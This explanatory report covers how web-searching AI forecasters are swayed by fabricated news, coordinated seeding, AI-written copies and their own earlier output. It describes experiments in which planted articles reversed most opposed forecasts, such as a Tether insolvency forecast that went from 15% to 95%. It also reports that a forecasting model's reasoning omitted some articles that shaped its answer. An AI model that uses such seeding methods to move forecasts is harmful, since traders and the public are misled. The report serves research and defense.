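# AI forecasters that search the web and the risk from AI-generated and planted content

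## How an AI forecaster uses web search, and where false text can enter

A retrieval-augmented forecaster is a language model system that searches for documents about a future event, reads them and gives a probability for the event. The event can be anything with a checkable outcome, such as an election, an interest rate decision or a company's next results. The system needs to search because a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and most of the evidence about next month's events appears after that date. The collection it searches, its archive, may be a news database, a commercial search index or the open web.

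Anyone can add to such an archive. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) notes that news crawlers take in articles from tens of thousands of websites without vetting them. Someone who wants to move a forecast can therefore try to do so by publishing something, without access to the forecasting system. Text written with no intent to mislead can also enter the archive and distort a forecast. How much either kind of text affects a forecast depends on how the system handles the documents it finds.

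### From question to probability

Most current systems follow a sequence of steps that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues developed in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), using models that are now long out of date. Suppose, for example, that the question is whether Norvane, a fictional airline, will file for bankruptcy before 1 July.

The system starts with the question, a background description and the resolution criteria, which state what counts as a yes. A language model turns these into search queries. Halawi and colleagues found that queries written directly from the question missed important considerations, so they also had the model split the question into sub-questions and write a query for each. For Norvane, the sub-questions might concern its lease payments, the price of fuel and how its lenders view the company. The queries go to news search services, which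 return articles published before the forecast date.

Many of those articles are irrelevant. A cheaper model rates each one for relevance on a six-point scale, based only on the title and the first 250 words, and the system drops those with low scores. The same model then summarizes the remaining articles, and the system passes the 15 most relevant summaries to the forecasting model. Its instructions are to restate the question, give arguments for and against, weigh them, and check the result against base rates (how often events of this kind happen) before giving a probability.

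The model's answer varies from run to run, so the system collects several. Halawi and colleagues combined six forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that discounts extreme values. Later copies of the pipeline often use the median instead. Lu and Zhang, for example, sample five forecasts and report the middle one.

Outside text enters mainly through the search results, and no later step checks whether it is true. The relevance rating measures only whether an article bears on the question, so a false report that Norvane has missed a lease payment would rate highly. The forecasting model then reads a summary instead of the article, so it may never see the missing byline or odd web address that would make a human reader hesitate. Taking the median of the sampled forecasts smooths out random variation, but it does much less to correct an error in the summaries, because all the forecasts use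 the same ones. Systems whose agents each run their own searches, such as the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, depend less on a single set of summaries, though the extra searches also give a planted page more chances to turn up. Some outside material arrives before the search, including the background description from whoever posed the question and, in some systems, a current market price.

### Brier scores and calibration

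The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Analysts average it over many questions, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts for the United States Senate elections of November 2026. One set comes from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The other is the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning and the market gave him 43%. He won, so their squared errors were (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. In Ohio, where the Democrat also won, the forecasts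 were 85% and 74%, and the squared errors were 0.02 and 0.07. Over the two races, the superforecasters averaged about 0.13 and the market about 0.20.

Under this formula, where lower scores are better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 90% expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

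Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, about fourteen of twenty events given a 70% probability should occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question. Of the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang used, 15% resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 15% to every one would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.127. That score depends on the share of questions that resolve yes, so a Brier score on one set of questions is a poor guide to the score on another.

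On the same 914 questions, Halawi and colleagues' full system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149 (lower is better). Without extra training of the forecasting model, the system scored 0.186 with news articles and 0.206 without them. Designers accept the exposure to false text that comes with search because reading articles improves the forecasts.

A planted article can make one forecast much worse while barely changing the average score across many questions. If it pushes a forecast from 20% to 70%, the score on that question worsens from 0.04 to 0.49 if the event does not happen, but improves from 0.64 to 0.09 if it does. For this reason, attack studies measure changes in the forecasts as well as changes in accuracy.

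### How good the systems are in late 2026

The main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not yet happened. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from databases of prices, conflict records and similar series. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had also become the first AI system to pass the superforecasters on the market questions. Much like the 2024 pipeline, it generates sub-questions and queries, retrieves current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and draws on several models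 for the forecast.

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), as of 11 August Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The scores use the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score *b*, adjusted for question difficulty, into 100 × (1 − √*b*). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The superforecasters' score is based on old predictions, made in July 2024, and on only the 57 market questions that had resolved.

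Some of this accuracy may also come from market prices that the forecasters are given. ForecastBench supplies a recent market price with each market question, and Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would earn 70.9 points. Of the 527 entries he tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once he corrected for the number of tests. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A high rank on the leaderboard for market questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a forecaster will do on questions that no market has priced, where it has to rely more on what it reads.

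Humans and AI forecasters also perform nearly equally well in head-to-head contests. In the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That margin is far too small to distinguish from chance, and a year earlier it was about 20 points. Humans still took the top four individual places. In a different Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, a bot was leading in late August and AI agents held five of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

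Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but the experts he spoke to still rate them below top superforecasters on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens). He says AI forecasters are appealing because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets cover only a small range of questions of general interest. An AI forecaster will answer nearly any question, including ones so obscure that there is very little genuine news to check a false report against.

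### Four kinds of contamination

A fabricated article is a news-style text that reports an event that did not happen. For example, somebody publishes a story that Norvane has missed a lease payment, the archive collects it, and the forecaster treats the missed payment as fact. A single article can be enough, and it doesn't have to state a forecast, because the model will draw the conclusion itself.

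Seeding means publishing content where AI systems are likely to find it, in order to change their answers. In coordinated seeding, one party spreads the message across many pages, such as forum threads, wiki articles, product reviews and small news sites. The individual statements may be false, slanted or even true, but their apparent agreement misleads the forecaster. For example, twenty posts about Norvane's empty planes look like reports from twenty observers, when one party may have written them all.

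The same illusion can arise without any intent to deceive. AI-generated text is text written wholly or mainly by a language model, whether true or false, and much of it is published in good faith. If a news agency reports a weak quarter at Norvane and a dozen websites publish machine-written versions of the report, the search may return all thirteen documents, which together give the forecaster only one piece of evidence. Any mistake in the original, or in an early rewrite, spreads with the copies. The size of this problem depends on how much of the web language models now write and how much of that the search tools return.

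A self-authored source is a retrieved document that the same model wrote earlier. Suppose a website publishes the system's analysis in March, giving a company a 40% chance of bankruptcy, and the system finds that page in April. Its earlier opinion now looks like outside evidence. Even if the analysis was accurate, the April forecast counts the March evidence twice.

These problems overlap in practice. A seeding campaign can use fabricated articles, and a model can pick up a false report, repeat it in a published answer and later retrieve that answer. But the problems need different remedies. Checking whether an event took place helps against fabrication but not against thirteen faithful copies of a true report, for which a forecaster needs to know who wrote each text, when, and from what source. A detector of machine-written prose would remove accurate machine rewrites and miss lies written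 by people.

All four differ from poisoned training data, which is text that an attacker plants and developers later use to train a model. Training on it alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the damage remains whatever the model searches for. A document in an archive doesn't change the weights and affects a forecast only when a search returns it. Once the operator removes it from the archive, its influence ends, apart from any copies and any forecasts already made.

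Fabricated articles differ from indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions to the model, such as to ignore its task or give a certain answer. The fabricated articles in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) contain no instructions, and the attacker has no access to the model, its prompts or its weights. A model that never obeyed commands found in web pages would still be vulnerable to this attack, because forecasting requires it to use news as evidence.

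Forecasting also differs from the factual questions used in most earlier research on planted documents. An attacker who wants a chatbot to name the wrong capital city either succeeds or fails. Lu and Zhang observe that an attack on a forecast can be useful even if it only partly succeeds, because a shift of 0.2 in the probability is already worth something to a person who trades on the outcome. The model is also less able to resist a false report about an event after its knowledge cutoff, because it has no knowledge from training to check the report against, as it may have for a capital city.

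### Exposure and effect

A planted text can affect a forecast only if it gets into the material the model reads. Exposure is the share of runs in which this happens. A common measure of the text's effect is reversal, which some papers call the flip rate. It is the share of forecasts initially opposed to the planted text that move to its side. For example, a forecast that goes from 30% to 60% after an article arguing for yes is a reversal.

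Some forecasts would have changed anyway. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on the same clean archive, 12% of the forecasts that could have counted as reversals crossed the 50% line with no attack at all. Experimenters therefore include a placebo, a control run with a neutral article, a genuine article or no new article, to find out how much change the attack did not cause. Putting these quantities together gives

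overall effect = exposure × effect once read + (1 − exposure) × background rate of change.

Two hypothetical systems show why the parts matter more than the total. In both, once the model has read the planted article, it reverses 70% of the forecasts that the article contradicts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40% | 10% |
| Reversal once read | 70% | 70% |
| Background rate | 10% | 30% |
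| Overall reversal | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34% | 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34% |
| Reversal without any attack | 10% | 30% |
| Added by the attack | 24 points | 4 points |

Both systems have the same headline figure, but the attack affects System A six times as much as System B. System B's problem is mostly that its forecasts vary from run to run. A better search filter would help System A a good deal, while System B needs more stable forecasts.

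Zhang and Stadie use two set-ups to measure exposure to the fabricated article and its effect once read. In the first, they put the article directly into the material the model reads, which isolates the effect. In the second, they add it to the archive and let the system search as usual, which also measures exposure. A simple system that searched once, by both keyword and meaning, found the article in 15% of runs. It reversed 76% of opposed forecasts when it had found the article and 20% when it had not. The formula gives an overall reversal rate of roughly 28%, of which the attack accounts for about 8 points.

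Multiplying a reversal rate from forced reading by an exposure rate from free searching gives an estimate, and probably a somewhat high one. The result is exact only if both rates come from the same runs. An article that an experimenter puts at the top of the model's reading may have more influence than one that appears fourth in a list of search results. Exposure may also be highest on obscure questions, where little genuine news competes with the article.

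### Why experiments use frozen archives

To avoid waiting months for outcomes, researchers test forecasters on questions that have already resolved, and try to show the system only what was available beforehand. Many rely on a search engine's date filter for this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, with the cutoff at the day each question opened. A language model scored every retrieved page for information from after the cutoff, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators on a sample of 134 pages. On Google, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and searches for 41% returned at least one page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

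Date filters can let through pages that contain information from after the cutoff. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but whose owners had updated it through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer through what it omits. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was none by 2024.

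El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaked answers affect a forecasting model's score, using 93 questions for which the search had returned at least one page revealing the answer. The model scored 0.24 with no pages, 0.24 with pages free of later information, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. Because the researchers chose questions with a known leak, the gap shows how large the error can get, not its average size.

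Removing the offending pages does not fully solve the problem, because a search engine may use later knowledge to rank old pages, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. An obscure warning about a bank may come first in today's results because the bank has since failed. Such leakage is one reason to doubt early reports that AI systems matched superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, found that none had ruled out leakage or statistical noise. ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about events whose outcomes are not yet known.

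An attack study has further reasons to avoid live search. A page that reveals the outcome can outweigh the planted article and make a fragile system look robust. Search results also change from day to day, so a clean run and an attacked run might differ in much more than the planted article. Finally, researchers would have to publish false news where traders, journalists and other AI systems could find it, and they could not retract every copy.

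Experimenters use a frozen archive, a saved copy of news or web pages that stays the same in every run except for the text they add. Lu and Zhang date each article by when a crawler collected it, because the articles' own publication dates range from 1995 to 2029. Zhang and Stadie save two weeks of news at a time and delete passages that reveal an outcome.

Testing on a saved collection makes estimates of exposure to planted text somewhat less realistic. A saved collection does not reproduce the ranking or spam controls of a commercial search engine, and it can be small. Zhang and Stadie's archives hold between about 2,900 and 4,500 passages each, so a planted article has far fewer competitors there than on the open web. Their exposure rates could be too high or too low for live systems. The effect of planted text once the model has read it should carry over better, since the model reads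 the same words in both settings.

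## How much of what AI search tools read is written by AI

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the web's text is now AI-generated. Their figures for 2026 range from 10% to 50%, partly because they count different pages.

### New articles and the whole web

The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which estimates that AI produced 49.9% of new articles in early 2026. The share rose from 36% a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 49.6% in early 2025, and has been roughly level for five quarters. Graphite sells search-marketing services, so it has a commercial interest in how companies view AI-written pages. It sampled 55,400 English-language articles and list-style articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite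 averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. For the first two, it counted an article as primarily AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. For GPTZero, it counted articles labelled "AI" or "mixed".

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector, on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, which includes many older pages, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. However, the Pew Research Center, which published the study, found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages may not be typical.

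The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), estimates that 24% of pages in the Common Crawl archive contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The study analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It sampled websites from six tiers, based on how central they are in the web's network of links, weighted the results to match the whole archive, and corrected for detector errors.

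The share also varies by type of site, from about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses to 29.5% on .com addresses. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites and 27.5% on the least central tier, which holds nine-tenths of all sites and includes small businesses and personal pages. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 points a year since. This is compatible with the plateau Graphite found in AI's share of new articles, because AI's share of the whole web can still rise as old pages make up less of it. Much of the recent growth may also be on business pages that are not articles.

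Newspapers contain much less AI-generated text than new articles in general. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in all. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It varied by subject, from about 4% for conflict and war to 16% for science and technology and 28% for weather.

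### How far to trust the detectors

Each of these estimates depends on software that infers authorship from style. Pangram learned from labeled examples of human and AI writing. Another detector, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both kinds miss some AI text and flag some human text. If a share *p* of pages is AI-written, then

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*),

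where sensitivity is the proportion of AI text that the detector catches. Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. The true share is then (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

It is hard to know which error rates to use. Graphite had three recent language models write 2,000 articles each, and its detectors missed less than 2% of them on average. Detectors do worse on real websites. Before auditing AI search tools in *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts they had generated themselves, and both caught every one. They then collected 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Assuming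 all 105 were AI-written, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero 30%.

False alarms are also more common on real web pages than on test texts. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written English test texts. It flagged 4.5% of English pages saved before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. Their second detector, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance on real web pages, according to their fitted model. The estimate of 24% therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram, and its narrow interval does not cover every way the fitted model could be wrong.

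Bestvater and colleagues found that 10% of English-language pages were AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% using the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram. Detector error alone does not easily explain the gap. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI-written text that the detector missed, but it would have had to miss about 70% of AI-written pages to account for the difference. Other differences probably contribute. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which removed about two-fifths of the archive. Their detector settings also seem to have been looser, since Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in Bestvater and colleagues' Pew study. How much each difference matters is unclear, so the share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 32.8%.

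Most of the studies use some version of Pangram, so their agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Three of the newspaper audit's authors work for the company that makes Pangram. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 that it had labeled human-written. GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the first group and 490 of the second. Detectors are useful for following trends and comparing large groups of pages, but much less useful for judging a single article.

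### What AI search tools cite

Search engines don't pick pages at random, so the AI-generated share of what a forecaster reads may differ from the AI-generated share of what is published. The closest available measurements cover the sources that AI search tools cite. These are an imperfect guide to what the tools read, since a page can influence a model without being cited.

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, drawn from collections of real users' queries. The four tools cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. The AI-text detector Pangram rated 16% of those as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The 25 most-cited websites, which included Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied 24% of all citations but only 3% of the flagged sources.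 Nearly all the other flagged sources came from rarely cited sites. One exception was a site that describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, which supplied 28 of them.

The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is too low to compare directly with the overall 16%, because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those with no text to test. If the proportion of ChatGPT's sources that the researchers could test were average, the figure would be about 10%.

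Graphite has published much higher numbers. In 2025, its *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* put the AI-generated share of cited articles at 18% for both ChatGPT and Perplexity. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a paper by two Graphite researchers, reported 38.9% for ChatGPT in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. That paper mainly simulates models reading their own earlier answers.

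| | Allaham and Diakopoulos | Graphite, 2025 | Druck and Smith, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 712 on politics, health and the environment | About 1,000, written from search keywords in ten categories | About 1,000, mostly asking for the best product, business or place |
| Pages counted | All cited sources | English articles and lists | Cited web pages |
| Detector | Pangram | Surfer | GPTZero |
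| Counted as AI | "Likely" or "highly likely" AI | More than half AI | AI or mixed |
| ChatGPT's share | 7.3% | 18% | 42.7% |

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap. About five-sixths of Druck and Smith's questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or brands. For these, 45.8% of ChatGPT's sources were AI-generated, compared with 27.5% for more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Companies publish many pages to influence comparisons of this kind. A question about a vaccine or a tariff is more likely to lead to a government site or an encyclopedia.

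The studies' different treatment of mixed authorship adds a few percentage points to the gap between their results. In Graphite's count of new articles, GPTZero labeled 6.4% as mixed, and Druck and Smith count all such pages as AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out Pangram's least certain category, "possibly AI", but it covered only 1.4% of their pages. The detectors miss some AI text, so the true shares are probably higher than reported. This should affect both studies in much the same way, because Pangram and GPTZero missed about the same proportion of the 105 test articles.

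Graphite's two figures, 18% and then 42.7% a year later, are not comparable because the detector, the questions and the definition all changed. In the only like-for-like comparison, Druck and Smith collected sources for the same questions in January and June 2026 and found an increase of 3.8 points. Graphite's line of business may help explain why its sample leans so heavily toward product comparisons. The result is informative about those questions but a poor guide to what ChatGPT reads in general.

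### What forecasting systems are likely to read

None of these studies measured how much of what AI forecasters read is written by AI. To measure this, a researcher would have to save the pages that a forecaster retrieves for a large set of questions and test them with detectors whose error rates on such pages are known. Until then, the share can only be inferred from studies of other systems and other collections.

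A forecaster that searches established newspapers for news of an election or a war probably reads little AI-generated text, perhaps a few percent. One that searches a broad news crawl or the open web will read more, especially on questions about small companies, consumer products or new technology. Large newspapers would seldom cover the fictional airline Norvane, for example, so many of the results would come from travel sites and minor business sites. In Graphite's 2025 data, 14% of the articles in the first two pages of Google results were AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. A system that reads only the top few results would therefore see less AI text than one that runs dozens of searches and reads far down each list.

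### AI-written does not mean false

Much AI-generated text is accurate, and an accurate AI-written report of a central bank decision is as useful to a forecaster as a human-written one. But the newspaper audit suggests that errors are more common in AI-written news. Russell and colleagues looked for hallucinated claims, meaning fluent statements that are wrong or that the source material does not support, in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written. They found at least one in 41 of the AI-labeled articles and in 5 of the human-labeled ones.

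Some of the errors could mislead a forecaster. One article said a public program would expire in June 2030 when the correct year was 2027, which would matter a great deal to anyone estimating whether the program would lapse. Another included quotes from officials that do not appear in the transcript of their meeting. The AI writing may not be the only cause of the difference, because AI-labeled articles are more common at small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind.

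Evidence from the wider web is less clear. Dolezal and colleagues studied pages saved by the Internet Archive up to mid-2025. They found no statistically significant evidence that more AI-generated text lowers factual accuracy online, as quoted in DrWeb's Domain's *New Research* (2026). Their method could have missed a small or variable effect, so the result does not show that AI text is as accurate as human text.

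Most errors in newspapers may still come from people, even if AI-written news is eight times as likely to contain one. Excluding mixed articles, the audit's figures imply that about 21 of every 1,000 newspaper articles are AI-generated and contain a hallucinated claim (5.2% × 41%), while about 45 are human-written and contain one (90.9% × 5%). The second number is rough because it depends on only five articles, but it suggests that even a perfect filter for AI-generated news would leave most of the false reports in the archive.

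## Fabricated articles in a news archive of 17 million

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, put false articles in the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, to test whether the articles changed its forecasts. Another model wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, which called for a short answer, such as a name, and a probability. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on another 2.5%. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt the evidence.

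The model's written reasoning reflected the influence of genuine articles less reliably. When Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles from the prompt one at a time, 460 of the removals changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary runs, so someone reading it would miss some of the articles that affected the forecast. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. Across both tests, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. An operator with access to a model's internals could use such a probe to detect that an article had influenced a forecast, but not to tell whether the article was true.

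Lu and Zhang added fabricated articles to an archive of 17.4 million genuine ones and let three AI forecasters search it themselves. Tests that put a fabricated article directly in the prompt leave out the search.

### The archive and the forecasters

Lu and Zhang took 500 resolved yes-or-no questions from the ForecastBench rounds of July 2024 to August 2025. Two-thirds came from Polymarket and the rest from three other forecasting platforms. The benchmark favors market questions with a lot of active trading, according to *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it. Many of the 500 questions therefore probably had real news coverage that a planted article would have to compete with.

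The archive consists of English-language articles that Common Crawl's news crawler collected from about 10,600 publishers between June 2024 and September 2025. For each question, the forecasters could retrieve only articles crawled in the 60 days before the forecast date. If the articles are spread evenly over the period, that leaves about 2.2 million per question. The crawler saved the text as well as the date, so the archive cannot include later edits like those El Lahib and colleagues found in search results. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays past news to AI agents, also uses a saved copy of Common Crawl's news, which its developers chose after they found problems with the date filters of search services.

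All three forecasters follow the steps of the 2024 pipeline and run on open models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

- The standard Qwen system uses the model Qwen2.5-7B. It reads up to ten articles that score at least 4 on the six-point relevance scale.
- The calibrated Qwen system uses the same model but reads at most five articles, each with a score of at least 5. Its instructions also stress base rates and advise skepticism toward speculative or single-source reports.
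- The Hermes system has the standard settings but runs on a model from a different family.

A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the fabricated articles, which argued for either yes or no. The attacker could not see the forecasters' queries and did not tune the articles to the search system. As a placebo, Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles per question. In repeat runs without an attack, the standard Qwen system's forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and its background reversal rate was 12%.

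### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives the results with five fabricated articles per question. A positive shift is a move in the direction the articles argued for.

| Forecaster | Articles argue for | Average shift | Shift beyond placebo | Reversal | Brier score, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen | Yes | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 0.250 → 0.451 |
| Standard Qwen | No | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 0.250 → 0.217 |
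| Standard Qwen | The side opposed to the clean forecast | 0.286 | 0.195 | 69% | 0.250 → 0.346 |
| Calibrated Qwen | Yes | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 0.184 → 0.432 |
| Calibrated Qwen | No | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 0.184 → 0.177 |
| Calibrated Qwen | The side opposed to the clean forecast | 0.346 | 0.233 | 73% | 0.184 → 0.372 |
| Hermes | Yes | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 0.226 → 0.367 |

The placebo, a set of balanced articles, raised the average forecast by 0.03 to 0.07. In the standard Qwen system, it moved 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%, so the attack accounts for 44 percentage points of that system's 74% reversal rate. The same upward drift partly offsets the effect of fabricated articles that argue for no, so their shift relative to the placebo is larger than the raw shift (0.097 + 0.036 = 0.133).

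The same articles reversed about as many of Hermes's forecasts as of the two Qwen systems', although Hermes's average shift was smaller. A preference for text in their own style is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the Qwen systems changed their forecasts, even though a Qwen model wrote the articles.

The calibrated system had the best clean score of the three. When the articles opposed its forecasts, its Brier score doubled to 0.372, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. But articles arguing for "no" slightly improved the scores of both Qwen systems. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes" and the clean forecasts were too high on average, so lowering a forecast usually brought it closer to the outcome. An operator who monitored only average accuracy could have mistaken that attack for an improvement.

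### Number, search rank and share of the reading

Lu and Zhang also varied the number of articles, using the standard Qwen system and articles that argued for yes. Of the forecasts that started below 50%, one article reversed 56%, three reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. These rates include changes that the attack did not cause. The placebo runs always used five articles, so the other article counts have no matching control. Subtracting the 12% background rate leaves about 44 points for a single article, and a one-article placebo might lower that further.

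The first fabricated article had the largest effect, raising the average forecast by 0.13. Five articles raised it by 0.215 in total and ten by 0.27, so the second to fifth added about 0.02 each and the sixth to tenth about 0.01 each.

The shift also depended on search rank. With five articles planted, the average shift was 0.26 when one of them ranked first in the search results and 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was between seventh and twentieth. It was about zero when the search found none of them, which supports the view that the articles worked by being read. When planted articles made up at least three-quarters of what the forecaster read, the shift was 0.39.

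The evidence on rank and share is weaker than the evidence on number, because Lu and Zhang chose how many articles to plant, while rank and share depended on the question. A planted article probably ranks first most often on questions with little genuine coverage, where the forecaster also has little other information. Some of the difference between 0.26 and 0.08 may therefore come from differences between the questions.

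### The Tether forecast

One question was whether Tether, which issues a digital currency meant to hold the value of a dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The market probability was 9%, and the standard Qwen system forecast 15% from genuine news. Its forecast rose to 95% when the archive included five fabricated articles, all of which passed the relevance filter. The question resolved no, so the squared error rose from 0.02 to 0.90.

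One of the articles, dated 5 February 2025, reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy protection after losing half its reserves. It quoted a "Jane Doe" of "XYZ Investment Bank", names that most editors would recognize as placeholders. The forecasting model read only a bullet-point summary, which may have omitted those names. The article carried a Reuters label, but Lu and Zhang found the publisher label made almost no difference to the forecasts. In its reasoning, the model treated the planted reports as "recent confirmed developments" and discounted the base rate.

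If Tether had filed for bankruptcy, 95% would have been a reasonable forecast. The mistake was to accept the filing as fact. A real bankruptcy would have produced many stories from many publishers, so the lack of any in the genuine part of the archive was strong evidence against the report. No step in the system checks for missing coverage. Counting supporting articles would not have helped, because the attacker had supplied five.

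The placebo article for the same question was not very neutral. It reported subpoenas from two regulators and an earlier shortfall of nearly $1 billion in Tether's reserves. An article like that would probably raise the forecast by itself. If many of the placebo articles also raise forecasts, subtracting their effect understates the effect of fabricated articles supporting yes and overstates the effect of those supporting no.

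The Tether question is one of ten that Lu and Zhang list because their forecasts shifted especially far, so it shows how the attack works but not how large its effect usually is. Another was whether Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. Fabricated articles lowered that forecast from 95% to 15%, and the question resolved yes.

### Why the relevance filter prefers fabricated articles

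The search retrieved 84% of the planted articles, and the relevance filter then scored them higher than genuine news, with averages of 5.8 and 3.4 on the six-point scale. An attacker writes directly about the forecasting question, such as whether Tether will fail within the year, while a reporter who covers the company writes about the day's events, which may have little bearing on that question.

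Part of the gap could come from a known weakness in model-based relevance ratings. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of four small open models with those of human assessors and found that all four rated passages too high more often than too low. When the researchers added the search query to the start of irrelevant passages, the model Gemma rated most of them perfectly relevant. A later Qwen model than the one Lu and Zhang used was fairly resistant to this, so matching words probably don't fully explain the 5.8.

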